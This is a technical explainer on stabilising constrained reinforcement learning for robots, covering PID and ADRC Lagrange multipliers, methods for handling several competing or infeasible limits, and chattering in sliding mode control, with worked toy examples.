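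As the toy model suggests, the derivative term removed the overshoot from both the ordinary and the PI versions on Doggo's button task, and cost approached the limit more slowly. Stooke and colleagues also raised the limit partway through training, from 10 to 35 for Point's goal task and from 50 to 100 for Car's button task. With derivative control, cost rose more gradually toward the new limit. They suggest that approaching the limit slowly gives people monitoring a system more time to step in.

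### Making the gains independent of the reward's units

To stop the reward's units from altering the effect of the gains, Stooke and colleagues rescaled the cost part of each policy step. If u = λ/(1 + λ), the policy moves in the direction

(1 − u)∇J − u s ∇J_C, where s = ‖∇J‖ / ‖∇J_C‖.

∇J is the change in the network's weights that would raise reward fastest, ∇J_C is the change that would raise cost fastest, and the double bars denote length. The factor s scales ∇J_C to the same length as ∇J, so a multiplier of 1 always gives reward and cost equal influence, whatever units the rewards are in.

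They tested this on Point's goal task, with rewards at a tenth, one and ten times their usual size, a limit of 25, a K_I of 0.001 and a K_P of 0.1. With the factor, the curves for cost, reward and multiplier were nearly identical across the three runs. Without it, the curves were very different, and with the largest rewards the multiplier had still not reached its final level when training ended. Results were similar on other tasks and with other gains. They also tried setting the factor by how much a reward-only or cost-only step would change the agent's behaviour, but this worked less well.

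The correction adjusts for the reward's units but not the cost's. The controller still takes as input the raw amount by which cost exceeds the limit, so counting each collision as ten would make every response ten times as strong. The same gains may therefore behave differently at cost limits of 25 and 200.

### Tests by other groups

OmniSafe, a widely used library of safe-training algorithms, includes both the ordinary multiplier and the PID version for PPO. OmniSafe's *Case Study* compares them on four tasks, with five runs of 10 million steps for each, and presents the distribution of episode costs over all of training. Costs reached large extremes with the ordinary version, and the PID version reduced these markedly. But the developers first removed data points more than three standard deviations from the mean, which may have cut off some of the worst episodes. The distribution also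 doesn't show whether costs swung regularly or varied at random.

*Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a rival method, compared the PID and ordinary multipliers and found no significant difference in performance, even after considerable tuning. On a goal task for Car, both had the same average task score. The PID version had a lower average safety cost (13.7 against 16.7), but the cost that only 1% of episodes exceeded was higher (83 against 64). A better average can therefore accompany worse rare episodes, which a limit on the average does not prevent.

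The most detailed independent comparison is a 2025 workshop paper, *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues ran PPO with both kinds of multiplier on four navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a newer benchmark with robots and tasks like Safety Gym's. The PID multiplier was much steadier on all four, but cost was unstable near the limit with both. An extended version added four tasks in which robots had to move fast without exceeding a speed limit, and neither multiplier kept average cost below 25 on all of them. The better multiplier differed from task to task, and sometimes between two limits on the same task. Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID control moves the stability problem into the choice of gains instead of solving it.

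The gains Spoor and colleagues used explain a good deal of this. They tested a single setting, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and no derivative term. Stooke and colleagues had used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1, and the ordinary multiplier in Spoor's comparison had an integral gain of 0.035, 350 times as high. In the toy model, gains of 0.0001 would give swings that last about 630 updates each and shrink by only 3% per cycle. Spoor's runs had 1,750 updates. The toy model's units don't carry over to a real robot, but the multiplier was probably steadier more because it changed slowly than because of any damping. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that a wider search over gains is needed.

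They also trained agents without feedback, fixing the multiplier at each of 25 values between 0.1 and 10. They did ten runs per value on each task and picked the value at which cost met the limit. This best fixed value differed between tasks and didn't simply rise with difficulty. The ordinary automatic update did as well as the best fixed value on the circle and goal tasks, and earned more reward on the button and push tasks. They attribute the advantage to training taking a very different course when the multiplier can change. So even an oscillating multiplier may work better than the best fixed one.

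Together, these tests support the claim that PID control can damp the swings, but not that it does so with every choice of gains. OmniSafe's *Lagrange Multiplier* documentation lists ten settings for the PID version besides the cost limit, including the three gains, the derivative's delay, two smoothing weights and the maximum penalty. SafePO's ordinary multiplier needs a starting value and a learning rate.

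### A moving target and an estimate of disturbances

Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) is an engineering method for systems whose behaviour is largely unknown. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, from January 2026, applies it to the multiplier and changes the PID scheme in two ways.

ADRC's first change is to use a moving target, r, which starts at the current cost and falls smoothly to the real limit along a critically damped curve. If cost starts level at 60, the limit is 25 and the speed setting, c_r, is 0.1, the target is about 39 after 20 updates and about 26 after 50. With a fixed target, the accumulated excess quickly becomes large, because cost is often far above its limit early in training. ADRC's integral term adds up only the gap between cost and the moving target, so it is less likely to wind up. The drawback is that the designer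 must accept early violations that a fixed target would have penalised.

The other change is an observer, a running calculation that estimates everything pushing cost up or down apart from the multiplier, such as noise and the policy's own learning. The controller adds this estimate to the multiplier to cancel the push. How quickly the estimate adapts depends on a gain, ω. When the equations for the observer and the controller are combined, the observer disappears, and what remains is a PID rule acting on the gap between cost and the moving target, plus a small correction for the target's own acceleration. Its gains are

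K_P = k_p + ωk_d, K_I = ωk_p, K_D = k_d + ω,

where k_p and k_d are two settings that the engineer chooses. With a fixed target, the method is therefore PID control with linked gains. The paper gives a lower bound on ω for stability and estimates it during training from changes in the measured cost, which is meant to spare the engineer a search. The estimate uses the largest ratio seen between changes in cost's acceleration and changes in cost. Two nearly equal readings could make this ratio very large, so noise may push ω up.

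The experiments combined the controller with four learning algorithms and used a cost limit of 25. The following figures are averages over training with PPO on a goal task for a racing-car robot.

| Multiplier rule | Share of training over the limit | Average excess | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81% | 31.2 | 54.2 |
| PID | 72% | 27.1 | 49.0 |
| ADRC | 47% | 12.3 | 30.1 |

The gains were much smaller in some other cases. With DDPG, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, ADRC exceeded the limit for 68% of training on the same task, compared with 72% for PID. At the end of training on a swimming task, ADRC with PPO exceeded the limit half as often as PID but earned slightly less reward.

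It isn't clear how much of this comes from the observer. The PID baseline used gains of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01 on every task. ADRC used k_p = 0.1 and k_d = 0.01, so if ω were 1, the equivalent PID gains would be 0.11, 0.1 and 1.01. PID with those stronger gains might have closed part of the gap. Tests that removed one component at a time suggest that the moving target matters. In those tests, the full method was over the limit for 33% of training, compared with 65% without the moving target, 54% without the observer gain and 79% for PID.

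ADRC still needs tuning. On the racing-car task with PPO, values of c_r from 0.05 to 0.25 gave violation shares between 33% and 63%. Varying k_p had a larger effect, with shares of 70% at k_p = 1, 33% at 0.1 and 20% at 0.01. All of these settings beat the PID baseline, which reduces the harm from a poor choice. But at the safest setting the average cost was 15, against a limit of 25, so some of the reduction in violations may have come from staying further below the limit than necessary. The stability analysis doesn't show which values to choose, because it covers only the average cost in a simplified model of training. It also doesn't establish that individual episodes are safe or that training finds the best available policy.

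### A multiplier for every state

All of these controllers set one multiplier for the whole task. If the limit applies in every state, a single multiplier tends to be too high in open space and too low next to a hazard. The alternative is a multiplier network, which takes the robot's current state as input and outputs a multiplier for that state, but such networks oscillate even more than single multipliers. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2026, proposes a method called ALaM to stabilise them.

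ALaM returns to Platt and Barr's squared penalty. Write F(x) for the excess in state x, meaning the expected future cost from that state minus the amount allowed. The policy's objective includes λ(x)F(x) as usual, and also ½ρF(x)², where ρ sets the strength of the penalty. When the policy trains on both, the effective price of cost in state x is

λ(x) + ρF(x),

or zero if that sum is negative. The second part responds immediately to the present violation while the multiplier network is still catching up, so ρ has the same role as K_P. The algorithm raises ρ by 1% whenever the overall violation is above 1/ρ, up to a maximum of 5.

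ALaM also trains the multiplier network differently from the usual method, which adjusts the network's weights in whichever direction raises the multiplier where cost is too high. That adjustment disturbs the multipliers of similar states, and its size doesn't determine how far the multiplier moves. ALaM first calculates the multiplier that each sampled state should have, which is the effective price above, and then trains the network to output those values by supervised learning. The policy takes 200 steps to adapt between rounds of this training.

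In experiments on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five runs each, the single multiplier and the ordinary multiplier network both oscillated heavily. PID control reduced the swings but often lowered the final reward. ALaM had the best overall balance of reward and cost. A version that kept the squared penalty but trained the network in the usual way oscillated more, so the penalty alone doesn't account for the improvement. The learned multipliers also made physical sense. As the robot's speed increased, they rose around obstacles, where it needs more room to brake, and fell inside the obstacles, which it would leave sooner.

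The ALaM paper cites Spoor and colleagues for the claim that PID control often fails to beat the ordinary update. The single weak setting in that study doesn't support so strong a conclusion. ALaM's own experiments are better evidence, although they too depend on how well the PID baseline was tuned.

ALaM's convergence proof assumes that expected reward is concave in the policy, that expected cost is convex in it, and that the networks can represent the required functions exactly. These assumptions don't hold for deep networks in general. An engineer also has to choose the ceiling on ρ, its growth rate, the interval between multiplier updates, and the amount of future cost allowed in each state. The allowed cost affects behaviour most directly. It should be zero in principle, but the experiments used 0.1 by default because a strict zero risked making the policies overcautious.

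## What changes when several constraints compete

Robots usually have more than one limit to respect. The delivery robot's managers might limit its speed as well as its collisions, and also require a minimum number of deliveries. The standard approach gives every limit its own multiplier, so the Lagrangian becomes

L = J − λ₁(J_C1 − d₁) − λ₂(J_C2 − d₂) − …

Choosing fixed penalties by hand quickly becomes impractical as requirements are added. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) trained a video-game character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and rarely running out of energy. They tried seven penalty sizes for each requirement. With the marker requirement alone, every penalty size produced an agent that met it, and many of these agents also did the task well.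 With the marker and lava requirements, only 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that met both and did the task well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations produced an agent that met them all and did the task well.

Automatic multipliers avoid this search, but they can fail for reasons that don't arise with one limit. The limits may be compatible while their gradients interfere with each other. The agent may have to alternate between behaviours to meet them. Or there may be no policy that meets them all. These problems need different remedies, even though their training plots can look similar.

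### Compatible limits with interfering gradients

Each update moves the network's weights in the direction ∇J − λ₁∇J_C1 − λ₂∇J_C2. Suppose the robot is breaking both limits, both multipliers are 1 and both cost gradients have length 1. The combined penalty then lowers each cost at a rate of 1 + c, where c is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. At c = 0, the limits don't affect each other and the rate is 1. At c = 0.9, the gradients point in nearly the same direction and the rate is 1.9. At c = −0.9, they nearly cancel and the rate is 0.1, so the robot keeps breaking both limits even though both penalties are active. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *LOCU*, attribute much of the instability of multiplier methods under several limits to this overlap and cancellation.

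The same two limits can overlap under one policy and conflict under another. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car that must stay in its lane, avoid collisions and keep above a minimum speed. In the situation they illustrate, staying in lane and avoiding collisions require nearly the same correction, while keeping above the minimum speed requires an opposing one. They call two limits redundant if the cosine of the angle between their gradients is above a chosen threshold, and conflicting if it is below a negative one. When an agent learns by trial and error, redundant limits penalise the same danger twice and make it overcautious, and conflicting limits can trap it near its starting policy. Yao, Liu and colleagues point out that neither relation is harmful in itself, since averaging the gradients should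 still lead to the best policy.

The proposed remedy, gradient shaping (GradS), uses one cost gradient per update. It shuffles the constraints and puts the first one's gradient in a candidate set. It then checks the remaining gradients in order, adding each only if it is neither redundant nor in conflict with any already in the set. Finally, it picks one candidate at random and multiplies it by the fraction of constraints whose gradients are in the set.

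Yao and colleagues tested GradS on simulated robots that earn reward for following a circular path. The two-limit version restricts leaving a boundary and exceeding a top speed, and these limits tend to be redundant. The three-limit version adds a minimum speed, which tends to conflict with the top speed. The table shows the results for a drone, averaged over four learning algorithms. "Worst cost" is the largest ratio of a cost to its limit, so anything above 1 is a violation.

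| Cost gradients used | Reward, two limits | Worst cost, two limits | Reward, three limits | Worst cost, three limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 230 | 0.84 | 312 | 1.75 |
| The most violated limit's | 242 | 0.84 | 314 | 1.70 |
| One at random | 425 | 2.21 | 633 | 3.06 |
| GradS | 367 | 0.92 | 551 | 1.01 |

With two limits, the drone stayed safe when trained with every gradient but earned less than two-thirds of the reward it earned with GradS. The relative loss was greater on a goal task for the Point robot with collision and top-speed limits, where PPO earned 1.5 with all the gradients and 16.7 with GradS. With three limits, using every gradient made the drone both less safe and less effective.

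GradS does not always stay within the limits. On the two-limit task for a ball-shaped robot, its worst cost averaged 1.10. Its convergence proof covers the costs but not reward. The proof bounds the size of the remaining cost gradient, but one term in the bound grows with the number of gradients that GradS discards and doesn't shrink with further training. The policy may therefore settle only near a point where the costs stop improving.

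### Solving for all the limits at once

GradS compares gradients by their angle in the space of network weights. Lim and Yoo object that this angle can mislead, because small changes to some weights greatly alter the robot's behaviour while large changes to others barely affect it. Their method, LOCU, measures distance by how much an update changes the policy's action probabilities. It also avoids windup, because no multipliers carry over from one update to the next. Each update takes the step that raises reward most, subject to a maximum step size and every cost limit, treating reward and costs as linear over that short distance.

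Such problems become numerically fragile when gradients are nearly parallel or very different in length. LOCU first drops any limit that the robot couldn't reach in one step, and any whose gradient is close to zero. It then groups nearly parallel gradients and builds its coordinates from one gradient per group, though all the limits it kept still apply. Finally, it converts these directions into perpendicular axes of equal length using Löwdin orthogonalisation, a technique from quantum chemistry that adjusts all the directions together. The more common Gram–Schmidt procedure adjusts them one at a time, so the result depends on their order and errors in early directions carry over into later ones.

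If the robot is already breaking some limits, LOCU ignores reward and looks for a step that reduces every excessive cost while keeping the other costs within their limits. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar recovery step for agents with several rewards. They also avoid multipliers, arguing that an error in either the policy or the multipliers can disrupt the other.

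Lim and Yoo designed their tests to make the limits interfere. In one series, the ball robot had to stay above a minimum speed, which they raised in stages from zero to 80% of the maximum. In another, they added near-copies of the existing limits until there were nine. LOCU met every limit in both series and lost about 21% of its reward. The rival methods lost between 26% and 49% in the first series and between 13% and 32% in the second, and often broke limits. The 13% loss is smaller than LOCU's, but it isn't fair to compare rewards when an agent earns its reward by breaking limits.

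In a harder test, Cassie, a simulated two-legged robot, had to walk to a goal within six limits on balance, height, foot timing, speed, energy and contact with hazards. Training began with body tilt and height at roughly 30 times their limits. SDAC, an earlier method that also solves for all the limits at each update, put large weights on limits with weak gradients, where they had little effect, and almost no weight on tilt and height. Lim and Yoo also tried a modern solver, which had similar trouble. It flagged only 2 of about 24,900 updates as inaccurate, so the difficulty came from the problem's badly matched scales. When they used the same solver with LOCU's coordinates, the results came close to LOCU's own, which suggests that the coordinates account for most of LOCU's success.

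Adding two looser copies of each limit, for 18 in total, did not reduce Cassie's reward, and the robot still met every limit by the end. By then, LOCU kept about five limits per update and needed about three axes. However, the method is not guaranteed to find the best policy, and each step satisfies the limits only to the extent that the linear approximation is accurate.

### PID control with three limits

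In an appendix to the LOCU paper, Lim and Yoo tested how well PID control works with several multipliers. They ran PPO with GradS on the ball robot's three-limit task, trying two values of K_P, five of K_I from 0.0001 to 1, and three of K_D, with five runs for each of the 30 combinations. Only a narrow range of settings, around K_I = 0.001, kept costs fairly steady near their limits. With a single limit, Stooke and colleagues had found a workable range spanning a factor of about 1,000.

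The comparison is only approximate. Each of Lim and Yoo's curves averages over every setting of the other two gains, so poor choices of K_D could make a good K_I look worse. Lim and Yoo also tried derivative gains as high as 1, while most of Stooke and colleagues' runs had no derivative term. GradS may also have made control harder. It uses only one limit's gradient per update, so a multiplier can rise for several updates before the policy responds to it, and that delay makes swings worse. Still, the test shows that removing overlap and cancellation doesn't make PID control easy to tune.

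Lim and Yoo also report that PPO with PID multipliers failed to follow the circle reliably in their main two-limit tests, with or without GradS. Yao and colleagues had got good results from PPO with GradS on the same tasks, which is further evidence that these methods depend heavily on their settings.

### Limits that require the agent to alternate

A robot watches two rooms on either side of a hallway. It must spend at least a third of its time in each room and as much of the remaining time as possible in the hallway. From the hallway, it must enter one of the rooms at the next step. From a room, it can either stay or go back to the hallway. A robot that tosses a fair coin for every move spends a third of its time in each place, which is the best it can do.

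*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) uses this problem to show that some policies cannot be learned with any fixed weighting of rewards. A multiplier method gives the robot a reward of 1 for each step in the hallway, λ₁ for each step in room 1 and λ₂ for each step in room 2. If both multipliers are below 1, the best policy returns to the hallway at every opportunity and spends half its time there. If either multiplier is above 1 and larger than the other, the best policy stays in the corresponding room forever. If both equal 1, every policy gets the same reward, so training does not favour the coin-tossing policy.

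The delivery robot had the same problem at a penalty of 2/3. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect it to be common. The best policy under limits often has to be random, although an ordinary reward always has a best policy without randomness. When the best policy has to be random, the right multipliers must leave several policies tied for best.

The result applies only to weighted rewards. Ding and colleagues' regularised method adds a bonus for randomness, which would single out the coin-tossing policy at λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 because a fair coin is the most random way to choose between two moves. The bonus favours the right policy here because the hallway problem is symmetrical, but in general it shifts the policy away from the optimum.

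Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead give the policy the multipliers as an extra input. During training, the trainer samples the multipliers from a range, independently of the robot's behaviour, and the policy learns what to do for each combination. The multipliers respond to the robot's behaviour only when it is in use. They begin at zero, and after every few steps each one rises if the robot has spent too little time in the corresponding room and falls if it has spent too much. Each multiplier in effect tracks how far the time spent in that room has fallen behind the requirement.

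In the simulation, the multipliers changed after every round of 10 steps, with a step size of 0.5. Suppose the robot starts by going back and forth between the hallway and room 1. It should spend a third of its time in room 2 but spends none there, so λ₂ rises by 0.5 × 1/3, or 1/6, each round. After seven rounds λ₂ passes 1, and the robot moves to room 2. A full round there lowers λ₂ by 1/3, which sends the robot back to the hallway. In the simulation, the robot never spent exactly a third of any one round in room 1, but it did spend a third of its time there on average over all the rounds.

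A proof shows that the limits hold in the long run with probability 1, and that the average reward gets within a fixed distance of the best possible, proportional to the step size. In a larger test, a robot had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and all 100 runs met all four requirements.

Damping every oscillation would be a mistake here, because the changing multipliers make the robot switch between rooms. If an engineer froze them, the robot would settle in one room, keep returning to the hallway, or have no basis for choosing between policies. Ordinary primal-dual training also switches between rooms, but slowly, because the policy has to relearn its response each time. In Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' run of 400,000 rounds, λ₁ passed 1 at about round 382,000, but the policy did not switch until about round 390,000. With the multipliers as inputs, the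 policy switched at once, so neither room fell as far behind.

The method requires the robot to keep measuring its own compliance after training, and the guarantee covers only the long-run average. A step size of 0.05 would bring the reward closer to the optimum, but the robot in the example would go about 60 rounds before first visiting room 2. That delay may be acceptable for monitoring, but not for a limit on something that does damage the first time it happens.

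Designers of safety-critical robots may also want a deterministic policy, one without randomness. In *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2022) found that requiring a policy to be both deterministic and the best in every state can make learning under a probabilistic limit unstable. Their algorithm adds constraints recursively to prevent the instability.

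### Limits that no policy can meet

It is easy to set constraints by accident that cannot all be met. If the managers demand an average of at least 9 deliveries per shift, the delivery robot must take the crowded corridor on at least three quarters of its shifts, and it will average at least 6.5 collisions. It therefore cannot meet the demand and also stay within a limit of 5 collisions.

The toy model shows what the multipliers do in such a case. The agent's boldness x is still its reward, but now x must be at most 0.9 and at least 1.1. Training follows

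x' = 1 − λ₁ + λ₂

λ₁' = α(x − 0.9)

λ₂' = α(1.1 − x).

The two errors, x − 0.9 and 1.1 − x, always add up to 0.2, so the sum of the multipliers rises by 0.2α per update indefinitely, whatever the policy does. The difference between the multipliers, D = λ₁ − λ₂, follows x' = 1 − D and D' = 2α(x − 1). These are the equations of the earlier toy model with a single limit of 1 and a multiplier that updates twice as fast. A plot of x would therefore show ordinary oscillation around 1, or even a flat line, and an engineer would have to plot the multipliers to see the problem.

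Suppose α is 0.01 and training starts at x = 1 with λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0, so x doesn't move. If the trainer divides the objective by one plus the sum of the multipliers, reward's share of the update shrinks towards zero.

| Update | λ₁ | λ₂ | Reward's share of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 11 | 10 | 4.5% |
| 100,000 | 101 | 100 | 0.5% |

Without the division, the reward keeps its weight while the penalties grow. In the toy model, the penalties cancel almost exactly. In a deep network, the trainer estimates each gradient from noisy samples, and large multipliers amplify the remaining noise. Roy and colleagues tested the effect of an impossible limit. They required their game character never to touch the ground for 7.5 million steps, then set a limit it could meet for the last 2.5 million. The multiplier kept growing, the network that estimates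 future returns diverged, and the agent's performance collapsed.

Even if training doesn't fail, the multipliers have to come down again once both limits can be met. This is windup, as with a single limit, but it can be harder to see when two opposing multipliers offset each other. Suppose the designer notices the contradiction at update 10,000 and lowers the minimum from 1.1 to 0.7. The best allowed value is now x = 0.9. But λ₁ is 11 and λ₂ is 10, so they still nearly cancel, and x averages 0.8, midway between the limits, while both multipliers fall by about 0.001 per update. It takes about another 10,000 updates for λ₂ to reach zero and x to move up to 0.9.

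### The Slater condition

Most convergence proofs rule out impossible limits by assuming the Slater condition, which requires at least one policy to meet every limit with room to spare. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?*, a 2026 analysis of multi-agent training, writes this as a margin δ > 0 by which some policy π₀ stays below all the limits at once. The margin matters because it caps the optimal multipliers. With those multipliers, no policy's Lagrangian score exceeds J*, the best reward possible within the limits. The score of π₀ is at least J(π₀) + δ(λ₁ + λ₂ + …), so

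λ₁ + λ₂ + … ≤ (J* − J(π₀))/δ.

When the delivery robot has only a collision limit, the parked policy makes no deliveries and stays 5 collisions below the limit. The best reward is 8, so the multiplier that solves the problem can be at most 8/5, or 1.6. Its actual value is 2/3. Once the managers also require a minimum number of deliveries, the parked policy no longer qualifies, and the designer can't assume that some policy satisfies both constraints with room to spare.

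Satisfying all the limits without a margin doesn't guarantee that the multipliers stay bounded. If x must be at most 1 and at least 1, x = 1 meets both limits. But any pair of multipliers with λ₁ − λ₂ = 1 is optimal, including 1,001 and 1,000, so they can be arbitrarily large. Yao and colleagues state the condition without a margin and say it keeps the multipliers bounded, which this example contradicts.

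### Remedies for impossible limits

A multiplier that keeps rising can be a sign that no policy is safe from a given starting state. In *Feasible Actor-Critic*, Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021) train a network that gives each starting state its own multiplier, and they prove that the multiplier goes to infinity when no safe policy exists. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, so it will hit an obstacle 30 metres away. A multiplier of zero indicates a state comfortably within the limit, and a positive finite one indicates a state right at the limit. In practice, they treat any multiplier above a chosen threshold as infinite.

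The warning can be false because a multiplier can also become very large when a limit is achievable but the agent takes a long time to learn how to meet it, as Roy and colleagues note. A designer can check by training an agent with no task reward, only a penalty on its total violation. If that agent can't bring the violation to zero either, the limits are probably incompatible. LOCU has no such warning sign. When two violated limits require changes in exactly opposite directions, no step reduces both costs, so LOCU's recovery step has length zero and the policy doesn't change. The engineer would have to log these zero-length steps to learn why the policy is stuck.

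Another option is to bound the multipliers. Roy and colleagues made the weights on the reward and all the limits add up to 1, which kept training stable through the impossible phase. The drawback is that unmet limits take weight away from the task. The agent had managed each of five limits separately, but when they were imposed together, it met them all without learning to reach the goal. Roy and colleagues solved this by adding a constraint that the agent reach the goal in 99% of episodes, and letting that constraint's multiplier raise the weight on the task reward.

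A less obvious effect of capping each multiplier separately is that it can favor one constraint over another without anyone choosing which. In the toy model with a cap of 100, λ₁ reaches the cap first because it has to offset the reward as well as λ₂. After that only λ₂ can adjust, and x rises until it averages 1.1. The agent now meets the minimum in full and exceeds the maximum by 0.2.

Slack variables let the designer control how the violation is divided between the constraints. A slack variable is the amount by which the agent may violate a limit, subject to a penalty. *MPC-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Verifiable Model-Free Control*, a 2023 paper on controllers that solve a small optimisation problem at every step, adds one so that the problem always has a solution. In the toy model, a penalty proportional to the total slack gives the same result as the cap, and the whole violation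 falls on the maximum. A penalty that grows with the square of each slack divides the violation between the maximum and the minimum. If the penalty is 5 times the sum of the squares, x settles at 1.05, which is 0.15 above the maximum and 0.05 below the minimum, and the multipliers stop at 1.5 and 0.5.

Sharing makes sense for two comfort settings, but not for a collision limit and a delivery target. In that case, the designer can rank the constraints so that the agent satisfies the more important ones first and then comes as close as it can to satisfying the rest. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 survey, describes a method called RESPO that ranks hard and soft constraints for several drones flying through a tunnel. If the maximum of 0.9 takes priority in the toy model, the agent settles at x = 0.9 and misses the minimum by 0.2. If the delivery robot's collision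 limit of 5 takes priority over its target of 9 deliveries, the robot makes 8 deliveries per shift, and the managers can see that it is one short.

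## How switching at a safety boundary causes chattering

The multipliers discussed so far mostly change gradually, and the swings they cause can take tens or hundreds of training updates. Other safety rules do nothing on one side of a limit and apply full force on the other, which can make a system cross the limit back and forth many times a second. Control engineers call this chattering and have studied it for decades in a method known as sliding mode control.

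A sliding mode controller keeps a system on a chosen surface by pushing it back at full strength whenever it strays to either side. Fridman and Levant (2002), in *Higher Order Sliding Modes*, describe this as keeping a constraint by "brutal force". If the controller could react instantly, it would switch infinitely often and the system would slide along the surface, hence the name. The controller works against unknown disturbances, provided that its push is stronger than they are. Utkin, Poznyak and colleagues, in *Road Map for Sliding Mode Control Design*, compare sliding mode control with PID control on a system with disturbances. The sliding mode controller brought the error to zero and the PID controller did not, because its integral term can cancel only a constant disturbance.

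No real controller reacts instantly. The book chapter *Chattering Problem* (2020) attributes chattering to imperfect switching devices, dynamics that the engineer's model leaves out, and digital controllers that act only at intervals.

### A rule that never settles

Suppose the delivery robot's shortest route runs along the edge of a marked-off area. Let x be how far the robot has strayed into the area, in metres, with negative values on the permitted side. Every T seconds the controller reads x and drives the robot back towards the edge at speed K:

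x_next = x − KT·sign(x),

where sign(x) is 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x. With K = 2 and T = 0.1, each move is 0.2 metres. From x = 0.5 the robot goes to 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and so on for ever, reversing ten times a second. The example has no noise and no disturbance. As Utkin and colleagues point out, a discontinuous rule always chatters in discrete time, even if the model is perfect.

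Taking readings twice as often halves the jumps to 0.1 metres but doubles the number of reversals. Delay makes the swings larger and slower. If each reading is one step old, the robot swings between −0.3 and 0.3 metres and takes 0.6 seconds per cycle. Fridman and Levant give the general rule that the largest deviation is proportional to the sampling interval or the switching delay.

The deviation alone doesn't show how much harm the vibration does. Levant (2010), in *Chattering Analysis*, proposes a measure based on the energy a vibrating system would lose to friction. Its simplest form is the total extra distance the system travels compared with smooth motion. The robot travels 2 metres each second whether it makes ten jumps of 0.2 metres or a hundred jumps of 0.02 metres in that time, so faster sampling keeps it closer to the edge without reducing the distance it travels. Levant calls this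 bounded chattering, and distinguishes it from a harmless kind, in which the extra travel vanishes as delays and noise shrink, and an unbounded kind, in which it grows without limit.

### Smoothing the rule inside a band

The usual remedy is to replace the jump at the edge with a slope. Let the robot return at full speed only when it is more than 0.4 metres from the edge, and at a speed proportional to its distance when it is closer. Inside this band the speed is 2 × x/0.4 = 5x, so

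x_next = x − 0.5x = 0.5x.

The error now halves at every step and the chattering stops. But suppose a sloping floor makes the robot drift into the area at 1 metre per second. The drift adds 0.1 metres at each step, so the robot settles where x = 0.5x + 0.1, 0.2 metres inside the area. Because the correction is proportional to the error, the robot can only offset a constant drift if a constant error remains. To keep the robot out, the engineer has to move the target line 0.2 metres back onto the permitted side.

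The abrupt rule also needs a margin. With the same drift, the robot can end up as much as 0.3 metres inside the area, because from just outside the edge it moves 0.2 metres under the rule and another 0.1 with the drift. At a hundred readings a second, this distance falls to 0.03 metres, while the offset from the 0.4-metre band remains 0.2 metres. The engineer could then narrow the band, but only so far, because at ten readings a second a half-width of 0.1 metres makes the error change sign at every step without shrinking, and anything narrower brings back the full chattering.

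The same trade-off arises when the delay comes from hardware. Igor Boiko showed in 2011 that a band eliminates chattering only if its slope is low enough for the unmodelled dynamics, and that a low slope may worsen performance. In one of his examples, where the actuator had a lag of about a hundredth of a second, the system was stable for slopes up to about 100. At 100.75 it vibrated about 16 times a second, and a slope nearly five times as steep barely changed that frequency. A continuous rule can therefore vibrate much as an abrupt one does. This is consistent with Levant's analysis, which shows that a continuous rule with a fixed slope leaves only harmless vibration when noise and delays are small enough.

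Another option is to weaken the push. Utkin and colleagues describe controllers that adjust its strength as they run. Lowering K from 2 to 1.2 shrinks the robot's jumps from 0.2 metres to 0.12 when there is no drift, but a drift of more than 1.2 metres per second would then carry the robot into the area.

### Delaying the switch

Hysteresis keeps the rule abrupt but separates the two switching points. If the robot reverses only when it is half a metre past the edge in either direction, it makes two reversals a second instead of ten. But it swings between −0.5 and 0.5 metres instead of −0.1 and 0.1, so the margin has to be five times as large. The robot still travels 2 metres a second, so hysteresis reduces wear from switching without reducing movement. Lecture slides from TU Delft apply the idea to a supervisor that chooses between several controllers and keeps the current one until another's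 score is better by more than a set amount.

A minimum dwell time instead makes the controller keep each choice for a fixed period. With a dwell time of half a second, the robot again reverses twice a second and covers a metre each way, but the position of the swing depends on where it began. From 0.1 it moves between 0.1 and −0.9, almost entirely on the permitted side. From −0.1 it moves between −0.1 and 0.9, almost entirely inside the area. Hysteresis also lets the controller respond as soon as an error becomes large, whereas a strict dwell time makes it wait until the period ends. But a dwell time limits the switching rate however noisy the readings are, while large noise can still trigger rapid switching under hysteresis.

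### Switching a derivative instead

In ordinary sliding mode control, the robot's position changes continuously but its velocity jumps. A higher-order sliding mode moves the jump to a higher derivative. The second-order version switches the acceleration, so the velocity changes continuously. It brings both x and its rate of change to zero. Dorel and Levant (2008) describe this as treating a derivative of the control as the new control. An integrator then produces the real command and smooths out the jumps.

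A second-order sliding mode can also be more accurate. Its error can shrink in proportion to the square of the sampling interval, while the error of an ordinary sliding mode shrinks in proportion to the interval itself. Sampling ten times as often could then cut the second-order error by a factor of a hundred. Levant proves that fast, stable sensors and actuators add only harmless vibration to such a system when the designer also makes the command continuous.

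The drawback is that a controller of order r generally needs x and its first r − 1 derivatives, and differentiating a noisy signal amplifies the noise. Fridman and Levant report that in practice the error in the first derivative grows as the square root of the measurement error, and the error in the second derivative grows as its fourth root. Ignoring constants, a measurement error of 0.0001 becomes 0.01 in the first derivative and 0.1 in the second. One second-order controller, called super-twisting, avoids this problem by using only x.

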